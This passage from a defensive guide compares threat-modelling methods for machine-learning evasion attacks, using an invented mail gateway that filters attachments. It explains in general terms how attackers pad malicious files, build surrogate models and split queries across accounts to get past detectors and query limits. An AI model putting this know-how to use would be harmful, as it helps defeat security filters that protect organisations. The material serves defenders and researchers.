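For the "permitted changes" part of a threat model, these constraints are more useful than a norm because each one can be checked on a real file. Attacks can still succeed within them. Pierazzi and colleagues took working pieces of code from harmless Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the altered apps evaded a well-known detector and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce. They assumed that the attacker knew the detector completely, so the result does not show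 how well an attacker with less knowledge would do.

They also proved that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the corresponding limits. If engineers could show that no allowed change to the features fools the model, they would not need to search for files that do. Such a proof would cover only edits within the limits, though. If engineers assumed that an attacker could alter at most 25 features, the proof would not cover a real edit that altered 60. A successful attack on the features, meanwhile, may be a false alarm, because there may be no working file with those features.

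### Query budgets in research and in practice

A query budget is the number of inputs that an attacker can submit and learn from. It depends heavily on the other parts of the attacker description. Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small image classifiers 100 times each, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. An attacker with full knowledge needed about 7 queries on average to fool the first and 21 to fool the second. An attacker who could only query the models for scores needed 63 and 72. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

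Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems, though a quarter did not answer all the questions. The most common arrangement (32.8%) let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs but withheld the model and training data. Another 25.1% allowed no access to any of these, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs. Only 4.1% gave third parties both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box attacker needs. Dropping the requirement for model access raised the figure to 34.6%.

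Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the minimum that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed:

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
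| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the 11 published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that few practitioners set. All 11 are still relevant to the 15.6% of practitioners who allow unlimited queries, but most of this research is little help in judging the risk to systems that allow fewer than 100. Grosse and colleagues recommend more work on attacks that use fewer than 100 queries and on transfer attacks.

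The survey probably understates what attackers can do. Practitioners reported only the access they knew about, and a company that leaks scores in its email headers may not know it. The questionnaire also grouped clients with employees, so the figures for third parties leave out an attacker who signs up as a customer. It had no question about whether outputs included scores, because people who tested the questionnaire found that too specific. The respondents were volunteers who answered in 2023, many of them from Europe and North America.

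The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two-person team that used 320 won but took 42 days, while the one person who used 608 finished in 12. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but a defender who looked only at queries would still miss the skill their attack required. The team with nearly 10,000 queries seems to have automated them, which probably took little human effort.

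Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others. Each blocked attachment gives a defender a chance to notice the attacker, while a delivered one may not. Eykholt and colleagues mention newer attacks designed to avoid such "bad" queries, but these attacks still make a few hundred of them.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers assume far too strong an attacker. In their view, studies often give the attacker the model or unlimited queries from the start and ignore the work needed to get them. A defence then has to be nearly perfect to be worth publishing, even though a real system would have other protections around it.

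Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model in full. They ask how medical staff would obtain the model, since the hospital's IT department would presumably run it. In a weaker version, the attacker knows only 30% of a week's access log, which is still about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 of the week's entries. The doctor would also see some of what colleagues do, but that would hardly make up the difference.

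*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), based on full access to deployed systems with millions of users, concluded that defences built into models had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate the assumptions those defences rely on. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

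The argument for assuming a worst-case attacker comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle states that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, because designers cannot count on keeping the design secret. Pierazzi and colleagues cite it to justify their fully informed attacker. NIST adds the practical reason that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak attackers. Athalye and colleagues, who broke many such defences, wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially".

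Eykholt and colleagues' own evidence partly supports this side. They reviewed four documented cases, including Proofpoint's, and in each one outsiders could query the system freely or obtain the model. In one case, a misconfigured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and security credentials that would have let an intruder download its models. They correctly see this as an ordinary security failure rather than a problem with machine learning, but the attacker would still have the model.

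They also tested whether attackers could be caught by looking for suspiciously similar queries. On the image classifier trained with adversarial examples, one such detector stopped 93 of 100 attacks by a fully informed attacker and 87 of 100 by an attacker who saw only scores. An attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries could nearly always escape detection, but had to guess how many past queries the detector stored and pay for the extra queries. Monitoring can thus make attacks considerably harder, at least on small images, but the results also show why defences need testing against attackers who know about them.

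The two sides are partly answering different questions. Assuming a worst-case attacker helps a team find out whether a defence depends on a secret, while assuming a realistic one is better for deciding which threats to deal with first. A team can also assume that the attacker is strong in some respects and limited in others. It is sensible to assume that the attacker will learn how the model works, since a leaked secret is hard to make secret again, but much less sensible to assume that the attacker can set features to any value, because the file still has to run. Assuming a limit on queries is reasonable only if something enforces it. As Grosse and colleagues warn, a security assessment should not depend on a setting that somebody can easily change.

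### The gateway's attacker

The team at the invented company writes the following description:

| Head | The mailbox attacker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get malware delivered to an employee in a form that the employee will open |
| Knowledge | Knows that a model scores attachments and what kinds of features such filters commonly use, but not the model, its training data or the threshold |
| Access | Can email any employee, learns pass or block through the contractor's mailbox, never sees a score, and can collect files to train a surrogate model |
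| Permitted changes | May add, remove or rearrange anything in the file and choose its name and format, but it must still do its damage, look like a business document and survive unpacking by the gateway |
| Query budget | 500 test attachments, sent at a rate of 25 each working day for four weeks |

The budget of 500 queries is a judgement. The team assumes that the company reviews its accounts every four weeks and will close the contractor's mailbox at the next review, which gives the attacker 20 working days. If the company skips a review, the attacker gets more queries. The team also assumes that more than 25 suspicious attachments a day to one mailbox would attract attention. The 500 attachments would not stand out by volume alone, since they are only 0.0025% of the 20 million that the gateway handles in 20 working days.

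*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) studied an attacker in much the same position, who has three tools but cannot see how they work. The first is a detector that, like the gateway, only accepts or rejects a file. The second checks whether the file is still malicious, which the mailbox attacker could do on a spare computer. The third changes the file. The study's method, EvadeHC, uses hill climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that bring it closer to its goal. The study showed that learned detectors are vulnerable even to this attacker. The mailbox attacker must also wait for emails to arrive, so the study does not settle whether 500 attempts would be enough.

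The team writes a second description for a fully informed attacker, who has the same goal and may make the same changes. This attacker also knows the features, the threshold and any defences, and can test a copy of the gateway's software without limit. The attacker could be a dismissed engineer or someone with material leaked from the supplier. The team considers this attacker less likely than the first, but keeps the description to find out how much of the gateway's protection depends on secrecy.

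## Methods for listing the threats to a learned component

Once the team has a diagram of the system and a description of the attacker, it can list the threats: what the attacker could do, to which part of the system, and with what result. Published methods combine a description of the system with a list of known kinds of attack. If that list is very general, the team can easily miss evasion attacks.

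### One threat through plain STRIDE

In one threat to the invented mail gateway, the attacker with the contractor's mailbox adds harmless text strings to a malicious document until the model's score falls below the threshold. The gateway then delivers the document to an employee.

STRIDE starts from the data flow diagram. In the usual procedure, which Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), apply to a hospital system, the analyst considers only the parts that exchange data across a trust boundary, and the type of part determines which of the six classes to check. Outside parties can spoof or repudiate, data flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and all six classes apply to processes. The output is a list of threats, each tied to one part of the diagram. For the gateway, an analyst might write:

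| Part | Class | Threat | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Spoofing | Someone forges a supplier's address | Verify the sending domain |
| Sender | Repudiation | A sender denies having sent a file | Keep delivery logs |
| Attachment in transit | Tampering | Someone alters a file on its way to the gateway | Encrypt the connection |
| Model | Tampering | An intruder replaces the model file | Restrict who can write to it |
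| Model | Information disclosure | Outsiders learn the scores | Keep scores out of email headers |
| Unpacking code | Denial of service | A huge archive stalls the gateway | Limit the unpacked size |
| Unpacking code | Elevation of privilege | A malformed file runs code on the gateway | Fix the bug and isolate the code |

These are all real threats, but the padded document would still get through if the company applied every remedy. The attacker writes from a genuine address, nobody alters the file in transit, the model is intact and the document is well formed. An analyst who already knows about evasion can classify it, perhaps as tampering, but an analyst who doesn't will get little help from the six classes. Adam Shostack wrote in a blog post, *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover such attacks unless the analysts had special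 training.

How the system is drawn also affects which threats an analyst lists. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier studies for drawing the model as an outside party. STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation to outside parties, so an analyst using such a drawing would never ask whether someone could tamper with the model or extract information from it. Jaal and Bahsi instead draw the store of trained models as a data store, and data preparation, training, tuning and monitoring as separate processes.

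They also list conventional and machine-learning threats together, because an attacker often needs one to carry out the other. For example, an attacker may have to get around an access limit before submitting enough queries to copy a model. The contractor's mailbox is a similar case, because it was left open through an ordinary lapse in closing accounts.

### The same threat through STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI* (2021), start from assets, meaning anything of value that the system uses or produces, and consider how each could fail. Their first version concentrated on data. A longer one, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), adds models and artefacts such as hardware designs. The analyst needs an outline of the component's life cycle, from its requirements through training to maintenance, and then works through five steps:

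1. List the assets at each stage, such as labelled data, the trained model and the deployed model.
2. Work out how each asset could fail, using questions from failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering. One of them is "How could the asset be abused or misused?"
3. Match each failure to the security property it would violate.
4. Look up the STRIDE class that corresponds to that property.
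5. Establish with the developers what would have to be true for the threat to occur.

STRIDE-AI redefines the six security properties for machine learning:

| Property | Meaning for a learned component | Class of threat if violated |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information the model uses or produces | Tampering |
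| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

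At the gateway, the deployed model is an asset whose purpose is to give malicious attachments high scores. The question about misuse leads fairly directly to the answer that a sender could write a malicious file that scores low. For deployed models, the published tables also list computing results that benefit "malicious third parties" as a failure, and name model evasion among the known attacks. An analyst who had never heard of evasion would therefore probably have it on the list by the end of the second step.

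The third and fourth steps work less well. The gateway's model did compute the score, so authenticity holds. Anyone may send the company an email, so it is hard to say that integrity or authorisation has failed. Availability fits best, because Mauri and Damiani explain that outputs should reflect the model's intended purpose, but the corresponding class is denial of service, which poorly describes an email that was delivered. Their table assigns all six properties, and so all six classes, to deployed models, which avoids the problem. The questions and the list of known attacks help the analyst here, but the redefined properties add little.

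In the published use case, a model predicts hardware failures at solar power stations from sensor readings. Mauri and Damiani identify spoofing and tampering as the threats to the stream of training data, and draw a tree of the conditions each would need. Cards at the power stations sign the readings, which prevents an attacker from inserting false ones. But the company adds the labels after the cards sign the readings, so an attacker could still switch labels on genuine readings. For the trained model, they consider an intruder who slows it until its predictions arrive too late. They rate all three threats as medium risks.

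This analysis is more specific than "protect the training data", but it never works through an evasion threat. A solar-power system was also an unlikely place to find one because, as with the factory pump, it is hard to think of an outsider who would gain from a wrong prediction. The use case therefore can't show how well STRIDE-AI handles evasion in practice.

STRIDE-AI is also weak on controls. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani say the method supports selecting controls, but in the conclusion they put selection outside the paper's scope and note that no framework of controls for machine-learning models was available. They suggest building one on distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter. A ledger could prove that nobody had changed the gateway's model or its scores, but the mailbox attacker changes neither. Jaal and Bahsi add that the diagram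 in the use case is non-standard and not clearly linked to the threats, and that failure mode analysis is complex for security staff with no background in safety.

### Ready-made lists of attacks and risks

A team can also start from an existing list of threats. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's guidance for doing this. To review a product's design, security engineers and data scientists answer a set of questions together, then use a catalogue of attacks to list those that apply. Each catalogue entry describes an attack and gives suggested defences, a comparable attack on ordinary software and a severity rating.

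Several review questions could expose the threat to the gateway. One is whether the model returns raw confidence scores. It doesn't, but discussing who sees which outputs might lead the team to the contractor's mailbox. Another is how the team would find out about wrong outputs that cause no error message. At the gateway, it would find out only if an analyst happened to label one of the delivered files. A third is whether the team has defined a well-formed input, which is less helpful here because a padded document can be well formed.

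The catalogue calls evasion "adversarial perturbation" and divides it into four variants:

| Variant | What the attacker wants | Comparable ordinary attack | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Targeted misclassification | The model assigns a chosen class to an input that does not belong there and may look like noise | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1b. Source/target misclassification | The model gives a particular input a chosen wrong label, such as "harmless" for malware | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
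| 1c. Random misclassification | The model gives any wrong label | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| 1d. Confidence reduction | The model is less sure of the right label, or staff receive a flood of false alarms | Temporary denial of service | Important |

The threat to the gateway clearly fits 1b. It also fits 1c, because the gateway can only block or deliver a message, so any wrong answer about malware is the one the attacker wants. One reviewer could therefore rate the attack as critical and another as important. The default ratings also don't reflect what a system does with its output. Variant 1b is rated critical whether the model protects a company's email or sorts holiday photographs. The catalogue is more useful for checking that a list of threats is complete than for ranking them.

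The entry for 1b also includes a warning that an attacker may be able to probe offline, leaving no traffic for the defender to notice. The gateway's team should therefore list a transfer attack separately from repeated attempts through the mailbox, because watching the mailbox would not reveal a transfer attack.

Shostack welcomed Microsoft's work and acknowledged how hard the problem was, but thought the work needed diagrams. A companion document describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan looks abnormal, and states that this requires no special privileges. Shostack pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write to the hospital's image store to put the altered image back. A diagram would have shown where the attacker was and which boundary the image had to cross.

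His other main objection was that the emphasis on review questions suggested a security adviser would arrive at the end of a project. He rewrote some of the questions in the future tense, so that "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" became "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" A team can discuss the second version while it is still free to choose other data. He also noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity.

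Wilhjelm and Younis (2020), in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation*, used Microsoft's threat-modelling material in the requirements phase. They started with a data flow diagram of an example system and used STRIDE to list the machine-learning threats to it. They then ranked the threats with Microsoft's "bug bar", a table of severity levels for different kinds of flaw, and looked up possible mitigations in its library of attacks. The team can use the resulting list to write security requirements. Evasion is on the list because the library includes it, so the analysts don't have to think of it themselves.

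Jaal and Bahsi object that Wilhjelm and Younis draw the model as a single process, without separating the application from the store of trained models, and list only machine-learning threats. Such an analysis could include the padded document but miss the unclosed mailbox that makes testing it practical.

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) compiled a much longer list for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They divided a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and described 78 risks. A team maps its system onto the nine components, as McGraw and colleagues did with Google's translation service, then considers the risks under each and lists those that apply, with suggested controls for some of them.

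Adversarial examples come first in the institute's top ten, even though McGraw and colleagues think that they receive a disproportionate share of attention. Risks that bear on evasion also appear under several components:

- **Evaluation.** A model that has memorised its training data is easier to fool.
- **Inputs.** The person whom the model is judging, such as someone applying for a loan, may control what it receives.
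- **Inference.** Hiding confidence scores from attackers also makes the system much harder for honest users to use correctly.
- **Outputs.** A wrong label may go out into the world undetected.

This helps the gateway team see that the success of a padded-document attack depends on more than the document itself. The team might then ask how closely the model fits its training files, or who would notice a wrong delivery.

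Shostack reviewed the Berryville list a month after Microsoft's guidance, in *Threat Model Thursday* (2020). He found that some risks overlapped, such as those for data confidentiality and data storage, and that the list mixed attackers' actions, things that could go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. He also asked how the institute expected people to use so long a list, and whether it had in mind a series of meetings between senior engineers. He thought the list was more useful as a finished analysis than as a tool for analysing other systems, though someone could build such a tool from it. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, later did so, according to Dark Reading's *IriusRisk brings threat modeling to machine learning*. The institute has also adapted the 78 risks to language models, in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024).

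MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques and groups them by the attacker's immediate aim, such as learning about the target or gaining access to a model. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS also describes incidents and demonstrations, including the bypass of Cylance's antivirus product. MITRE updates it regularly and has added techniques against language models and AI agents, so a team should record which version it used.

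ATLAS suits evasion well because it covers an attacker's preparation as well as the final step. For the gateway, the team could look up techniques for using somebody else's account, building a surrogate model and crafting adversarial data. But ATLAS has no procedure for getting from a diagram to the techniques that apply, so a team that only read through it would have a long list of attacks on other systems without knowing which were relevant to its own.

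### Matching known attacks to the system

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", gives steps for listing the attacks on an AI project. The analyst starts with a standard diagram of how developers build and deploy AI software, deletes whatever the project does not use and adds whatever is missing. The analyst then notes, for each process in order, the attacks from ADMIn's taxonomy that could occur there. A fifth, optional step assigns the attacks to STRIDE classes. The output is a diagram of the project marked with attacks.

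Evasion has its own entry under attacks on inputs, with subdivisions for natural language, images and video, and changes to real-world objects. None of these obviously fits a malicious document whose strings and scripts a model has turned into features, so the gateway's team would have to use the general entry.

Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of two systems in New Zealand, an app that identifies plants and animals from photographs and software that finds potholes. They judged image-based evasion possible in both because both take images. This shows that an attack could happen, but they do not report who would want to make the app misidentify a plant. A team that uses ADMIn should apply the scope test first, or it may spend time on attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out.

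The optional fifth step also shows that the classification of evasion is unsettled. Kumar and colleagues call it spoofing, and add repudiation because the attacker could deny the act without good logs. Marshall and colleagues compare it with elevation of privilege or denial of service, depending on the variant. Shostack regarded the altered X-ray as tampering, and STRIDE-AI assigns all six classes to a deployed model. If a company sends denial-of-service threats to the staff who keep its servers running, those staff would receive the padded-document threat under one of these schemes. It is safer to record evasion under its own name, along with the attacker, the part of the system and the result.

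Kumar and colleagues start from attacks partly because an analysis of assets may suit an AI product's developers better than its buyers. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues for starting from assets, and pays more attention to what the attacker can reach. Defenders first list the capabilities an adversary could gain over each asset, including assets from a supplier. They also list the capabilities that each known attack requires. Software then compares these lists to identify which attacks are possible.

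For the mailbox attacker, this would exclude attacks that need the model's scores but keep a transfer attack. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the record of the attacker's capabilities. Proofpoint's engineers might well have recorded that outsiders could not see scores, and the software would then have ruled out the method that researchers used.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool that automates more of the work. The user names the most important asset and security goal, then draws the system using 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data or a prompt. The tool reads the assets from the drawing and searches versions of three catalogues: ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user discards irrelevant suggestions and looks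 up controls for the rest. The tool then produces a list of threats and controls, and the user can add an estimate of financial losses.

To test the tool, four experts first analysed a healthcare platform by hand and identified 44 threats. The tool's collection of 96 threats included all 44. Seven people with no background in security then analysed the same platform with the tool. According to the experts, four of them (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) found all the relevant threats. No non-experts did the task without the tool, so it is not clear how much the tool contributed. The participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with individual scores from 45 to 85.

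In a second trial, a law firm was considering a language model to draft objection letters and chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal. The tool identified ten assets, showed the four relevant to that goal and suggested six threats to them. The user cut these to three by excluding threats that arise during development. This made the list manageable, but the choice of goal could easily hide evasion. A wrong score at the mail gateway does not disclose any data, so if the gateway's team chose confidentiality, it might not see the padded document among the tool's suggestions. The team should choose integrity or look at the unfiltered list.

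### A comparison on one company's system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) is the only study here that applied several of these methods to the same system. The researchers searched for methods suitable for systems that include generative AI. They found 337 papers and kept 137 after reading titles and abstracts, then eight after reading the full texts. The eight included STRIDE-AI and the method of Wilhjelm and Younis, but the researchers passed over both because they were designed for older kinds of machine learning.

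They applied three methods themselves: ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and a framework by Gülen and colleagues for companies that offer AI as a service. The system belonged to a small or medium-sized company. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports, and language models do part of the work. The researchers compared the threats that each method produced with ten categories in a list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. One category, on weaknesses in how a system stores text as numbers, did not apply. The results for the other nine were:

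| OWASP category | AI-as-a-service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that a model obeys) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning of data or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption of computing resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper handling of outputs | No | No | No |
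| Excessive agency (a model with too much freedom to act) | No | No | No |
| Leakage of the system's own instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

None of the three methods covered more than four of the nine. They all did best on attacks through inputs and training data, and did badly on what happens after the model produces an answer. Those later effects also matter for a classifier, because a team needs to know what a wrong label will trigger.

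The study provides little evidence about evasion of classifiers, though. The system used language models, and OWASP's list has no category for evasion, so including it could not increase the number of categories a method covered. The AI-as-a-service framework includes evasion but covered the fewest categories. The results also come from a single system and depend on the researchers' judgement of which threats belonged in which category.

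Seven of the company's development staff then rated the methods, and ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, including the effort regular use would take. The staff based their ratings on a report by the researchers that described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list, and had not applied any of the methods themselves. Their ratings are therefore first impressions, and the coverage results may have influenced them. Their comments are probably more informative than their scores. One said that prompt injection had been "a real eye-opener", and staff wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing task-tracking system.

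### Choosing a method

No study has measured which method uncovers the most evasion threats, so the choice depends mainly on the team's skills and the system. General methods cover ordinary weaknesses and specialised ones cover evasion, so it makes sense to combine them. The gateway's team, for instance, could use plain STRIDE on the whole diagram, ask STRIDE-AI's questions about the deployed model and look up the preparatory steps in ATLAS.

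| Method | Team it suits | System it suits | What to watch for with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain STRIDE | Security engineers who already use it | Any system with a data flow diagram | Add evasion by hand, since the six classes may not prompt it |
| STRIDE-AI | Security and machine-learning staff with time for a detailed analysis | A component that the organisation trains itself | Rely on the questions and known attacks more than the property definitions |
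| Microsoft's 2019 guidance | A mixed team that needs questions to start a discussion | A product with a draft design | Draw a diagram first, and do not rely on the default severities |
| Wilhjelm and Younis's method | A team writing its first security requirements | A simple system with a bought-in model | Add ordinary threats, such as stolen or unclosed accounts |
| Berryville risk analysis | Specialists in machine-learning security | A large or unusual system that merits a long study | Look beyond the entry for adversarial examples |
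| MITRE ATLAS | A team that already has an analysis procedure | A system with determined attackers, such as a malware filter | Select techniques that fit the attacker's access |
| ADMIn | Developers or buyers who want a short procedure | Software that takes images or text | Check first that somebody would gain from a wrong output |
| ThreatFinderAI | A team with few security specialists | A system with many AI assets, including language models | Choose integrity as the goal, or read the unfiltered list |

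## Ranking evasion threats by likelihood, cost and harm

A threat list can have dozens of entries, so the team has to decide which to address first. The usual method is to multiply estimates of each attack's likelihood and harm. But nobody has figures for evasion attacks comparable to the years of claims that insurers use to make these estimates for car theft. Apruzzese and colleagues found little evidence of adversarial examples in real attacks, and a successful attack on a filter may leave no trace because the filter has labelled the input as harmless.

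Laboratory success rates measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it, with whatever access the researchers assumed, so they do not fill this gap. Suppose one attack on the mail gateway works 90% of the time but attackers try it once in ten years, while another works 5% of the time and attackers try it every day. The first succeeds about once in 11 years and the second about 18 times a year, so a ranking by success rate would wrongly put the first above the second.

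### Attack trees

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps needed to reach it. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, adapted these trees so that they could include measured error rates. Their tree has seven types of node, and an analyst calculates two figures for each, working from the bottom up:

| Node | What it represents | Attack probability | Minimum queries |
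|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The goal, such as making a car misread a stop sign | Weighted sum of its branches | Lowest of its branches |
| Attribute | A property of the attack, such as whether it is physical or digital | Weighted sum of its branches | Lowest of its branches |
| Scenario | One complete way to carry out the attack | Method list × conventional list | Method list + conventional list |
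| Method list | The methods that would suit the scenario | Highest of its methods | Lowest of its methods |
| Method | One technique for making adversarial examples | Measured error rate × assigned frequency | Queries the technique needs |
| Conventional list | The other steps that the scenario needs | Product of its steps | Sum of its steps |
| Conventional attack | One such step, such as putting stickers on a sign | Assigned probability | Queries the step needs |

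Yamaguchi and Aoki score the method list by its highest value because they assume the attacker will choose the best technique. They multiply the values of the conventional steps because all of the steps have to succeed. They leave white-box branches out of the query calculation because an attacker who has the model doesn't need to query the target.

Suppose a sticker design fools a classifier on 60% of test images and has an assigned frequency of 0.7, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The attacker must also obtain information about the model and put up the stickers, and each of these steps has a probability of 0.1. The scenario's value is 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0042. If white-box attacks have a weight of 0.1, this scenario adds 0.00042 to the total.

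Yamaguchi and Aoki used the method to compare protections for a system that classifies pictures of clothing. Two of these were adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, and query restriction, which blocks an account that submits too many inputs:

| System | Attack probability | Relative to the plain system |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 |
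| Query restriction | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.027 |
| Both | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 |

Adversarial training stopped the white-box attacks and reduced the error rates of most transfer attacks to zero, but it made the score worse because one query-based method fooled the retrained model more often than the original. Queries were already the easiest way to attack, and the tree counts only the best method in each scenario, so this one increase outweighed the improvements elsewhere. Once query restriction had blocked query-based attacks, adversarial training roughly halved the remaining score.

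This result is useful because a team that looked only at the average over all methods might have concluded that adversarial training was enough. The numbers are much less reliable, because Yamaguchi and Aoki measured error rates on 50 images, so each image counts for two percentage points. One query method scored 0.56, which implies that it fooled 31 of the 50. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to three quarters.

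Yamaguchi and Aoki set the other inputs by judgement. They gave methods available in a public software library a frequency of 0.9 and the rest 0.7. They gave the conventional steps probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1, although they suggest that analysts could take such figures from crime reports. For the attacker's knowledge, they gave query attacks a weight of 0.6, transfer attacks 0.3 and white-box attacks 0.1. Adversarial training might have lowered the total if transfer attacks had had a much higher weight. The final score is therefore useful only for comparing designs under the same assumptions, and is not the chance of an attack in a given year.

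The estimated benefit of query restriction also assumes that an attacker uses only one account. Yamaguchi and Aoki calculated that a black-box attacker needs at least 50 queries, used this figure to set the limit, and assigned a probability of zero to every method that needs more. But the limit applies to each account, so an attacker could split the 100 queries needed by the method that scored 0.56 between two accounts. Unless the service can detect that the same person is using both, the restriction may achieve much less than the 37-fold reduction in the table.

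### Expert scores and attack graphs

Bitton and colleagues instead asked eight specialists in machine learning and security to judge severity by comparing attributes of attacks in pairs. For example, the specialists judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data resembling the training data or to alter what a sensor measures, and by how much. The researchers turned these comparisons into weights using the analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for group decisions. They also used it to check each person's answers for contradictions, and the specialists had to revise answers that were too inconsistent.

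The eight experts considered the model file the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain. They gave more weight to what the attacker needs than to the attack's impact or success rate. As a result, black-box evasion attacks that use only the model's decisions ranked among the most severe, and poisoning attacks scored fairly low because the attacker needs write access to the training data. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as strong, but they could all be wrong about what real attackers find difficult.

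A severity score for an attack does not account for the network around the model. Bitton and colleagues therefore extended MulVAL, an open-source program that takes a description of a network and its known flaws and produces an attack graph, which shows how an attacker could combine those flaws. The extension adds models, training data and attacks on them. The risk of each path through the graph is its impact multiplied by the likelihood of every step the attacker needs.

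They demonstrated this on an invented company network with two paths to a wrong output. On the first path, the attacker queries a public prediction service and evades its model. The likelihood is about 0.6 and the impact 0.33, so the risk is 0.2. On the second, the attacker breaks into a web server (0.71), then into the store of features (0.61), and poisons the training data (0.35). The impact is higher, at 0.66, but the risk is only

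0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.1.

The company should therefore deal with evasion first, but this conclusion depends on a single value. The published formula assigns 0.71 to attacks with low performance, whereas the example uses 0.35. With 0.71, the two paths would tie at about 0.2. The value of 0.35 makes more sense, since an attack that performs badly should be less likely to succeed. The three possible values (0.35, 0.61 and 0.71) come from an older scoring system for ordinary software flaws, not from data on how often models are attacked.

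The graph's structure is more useful than its numbers. At the mail gateway, it would link the contractor's still-open mailbox to the probing attack and show that closing the mailbox would block that path, which Microsoft's fixed severity ratings cannot show.

### Feasibility ratings from vehicle security

Car makers face the same lack of data. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, has analysts combine the impact of an attack with a rating of its feasibility, from very low to high. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the three ways of rating feasibility that the standard offers as examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, with more points for a more demanding attack. The gateway's team could apply it to its two attackers like this:

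| Factor | Points | Mailbox attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 0 |
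| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | **11 (high)** | **21 (low)** |

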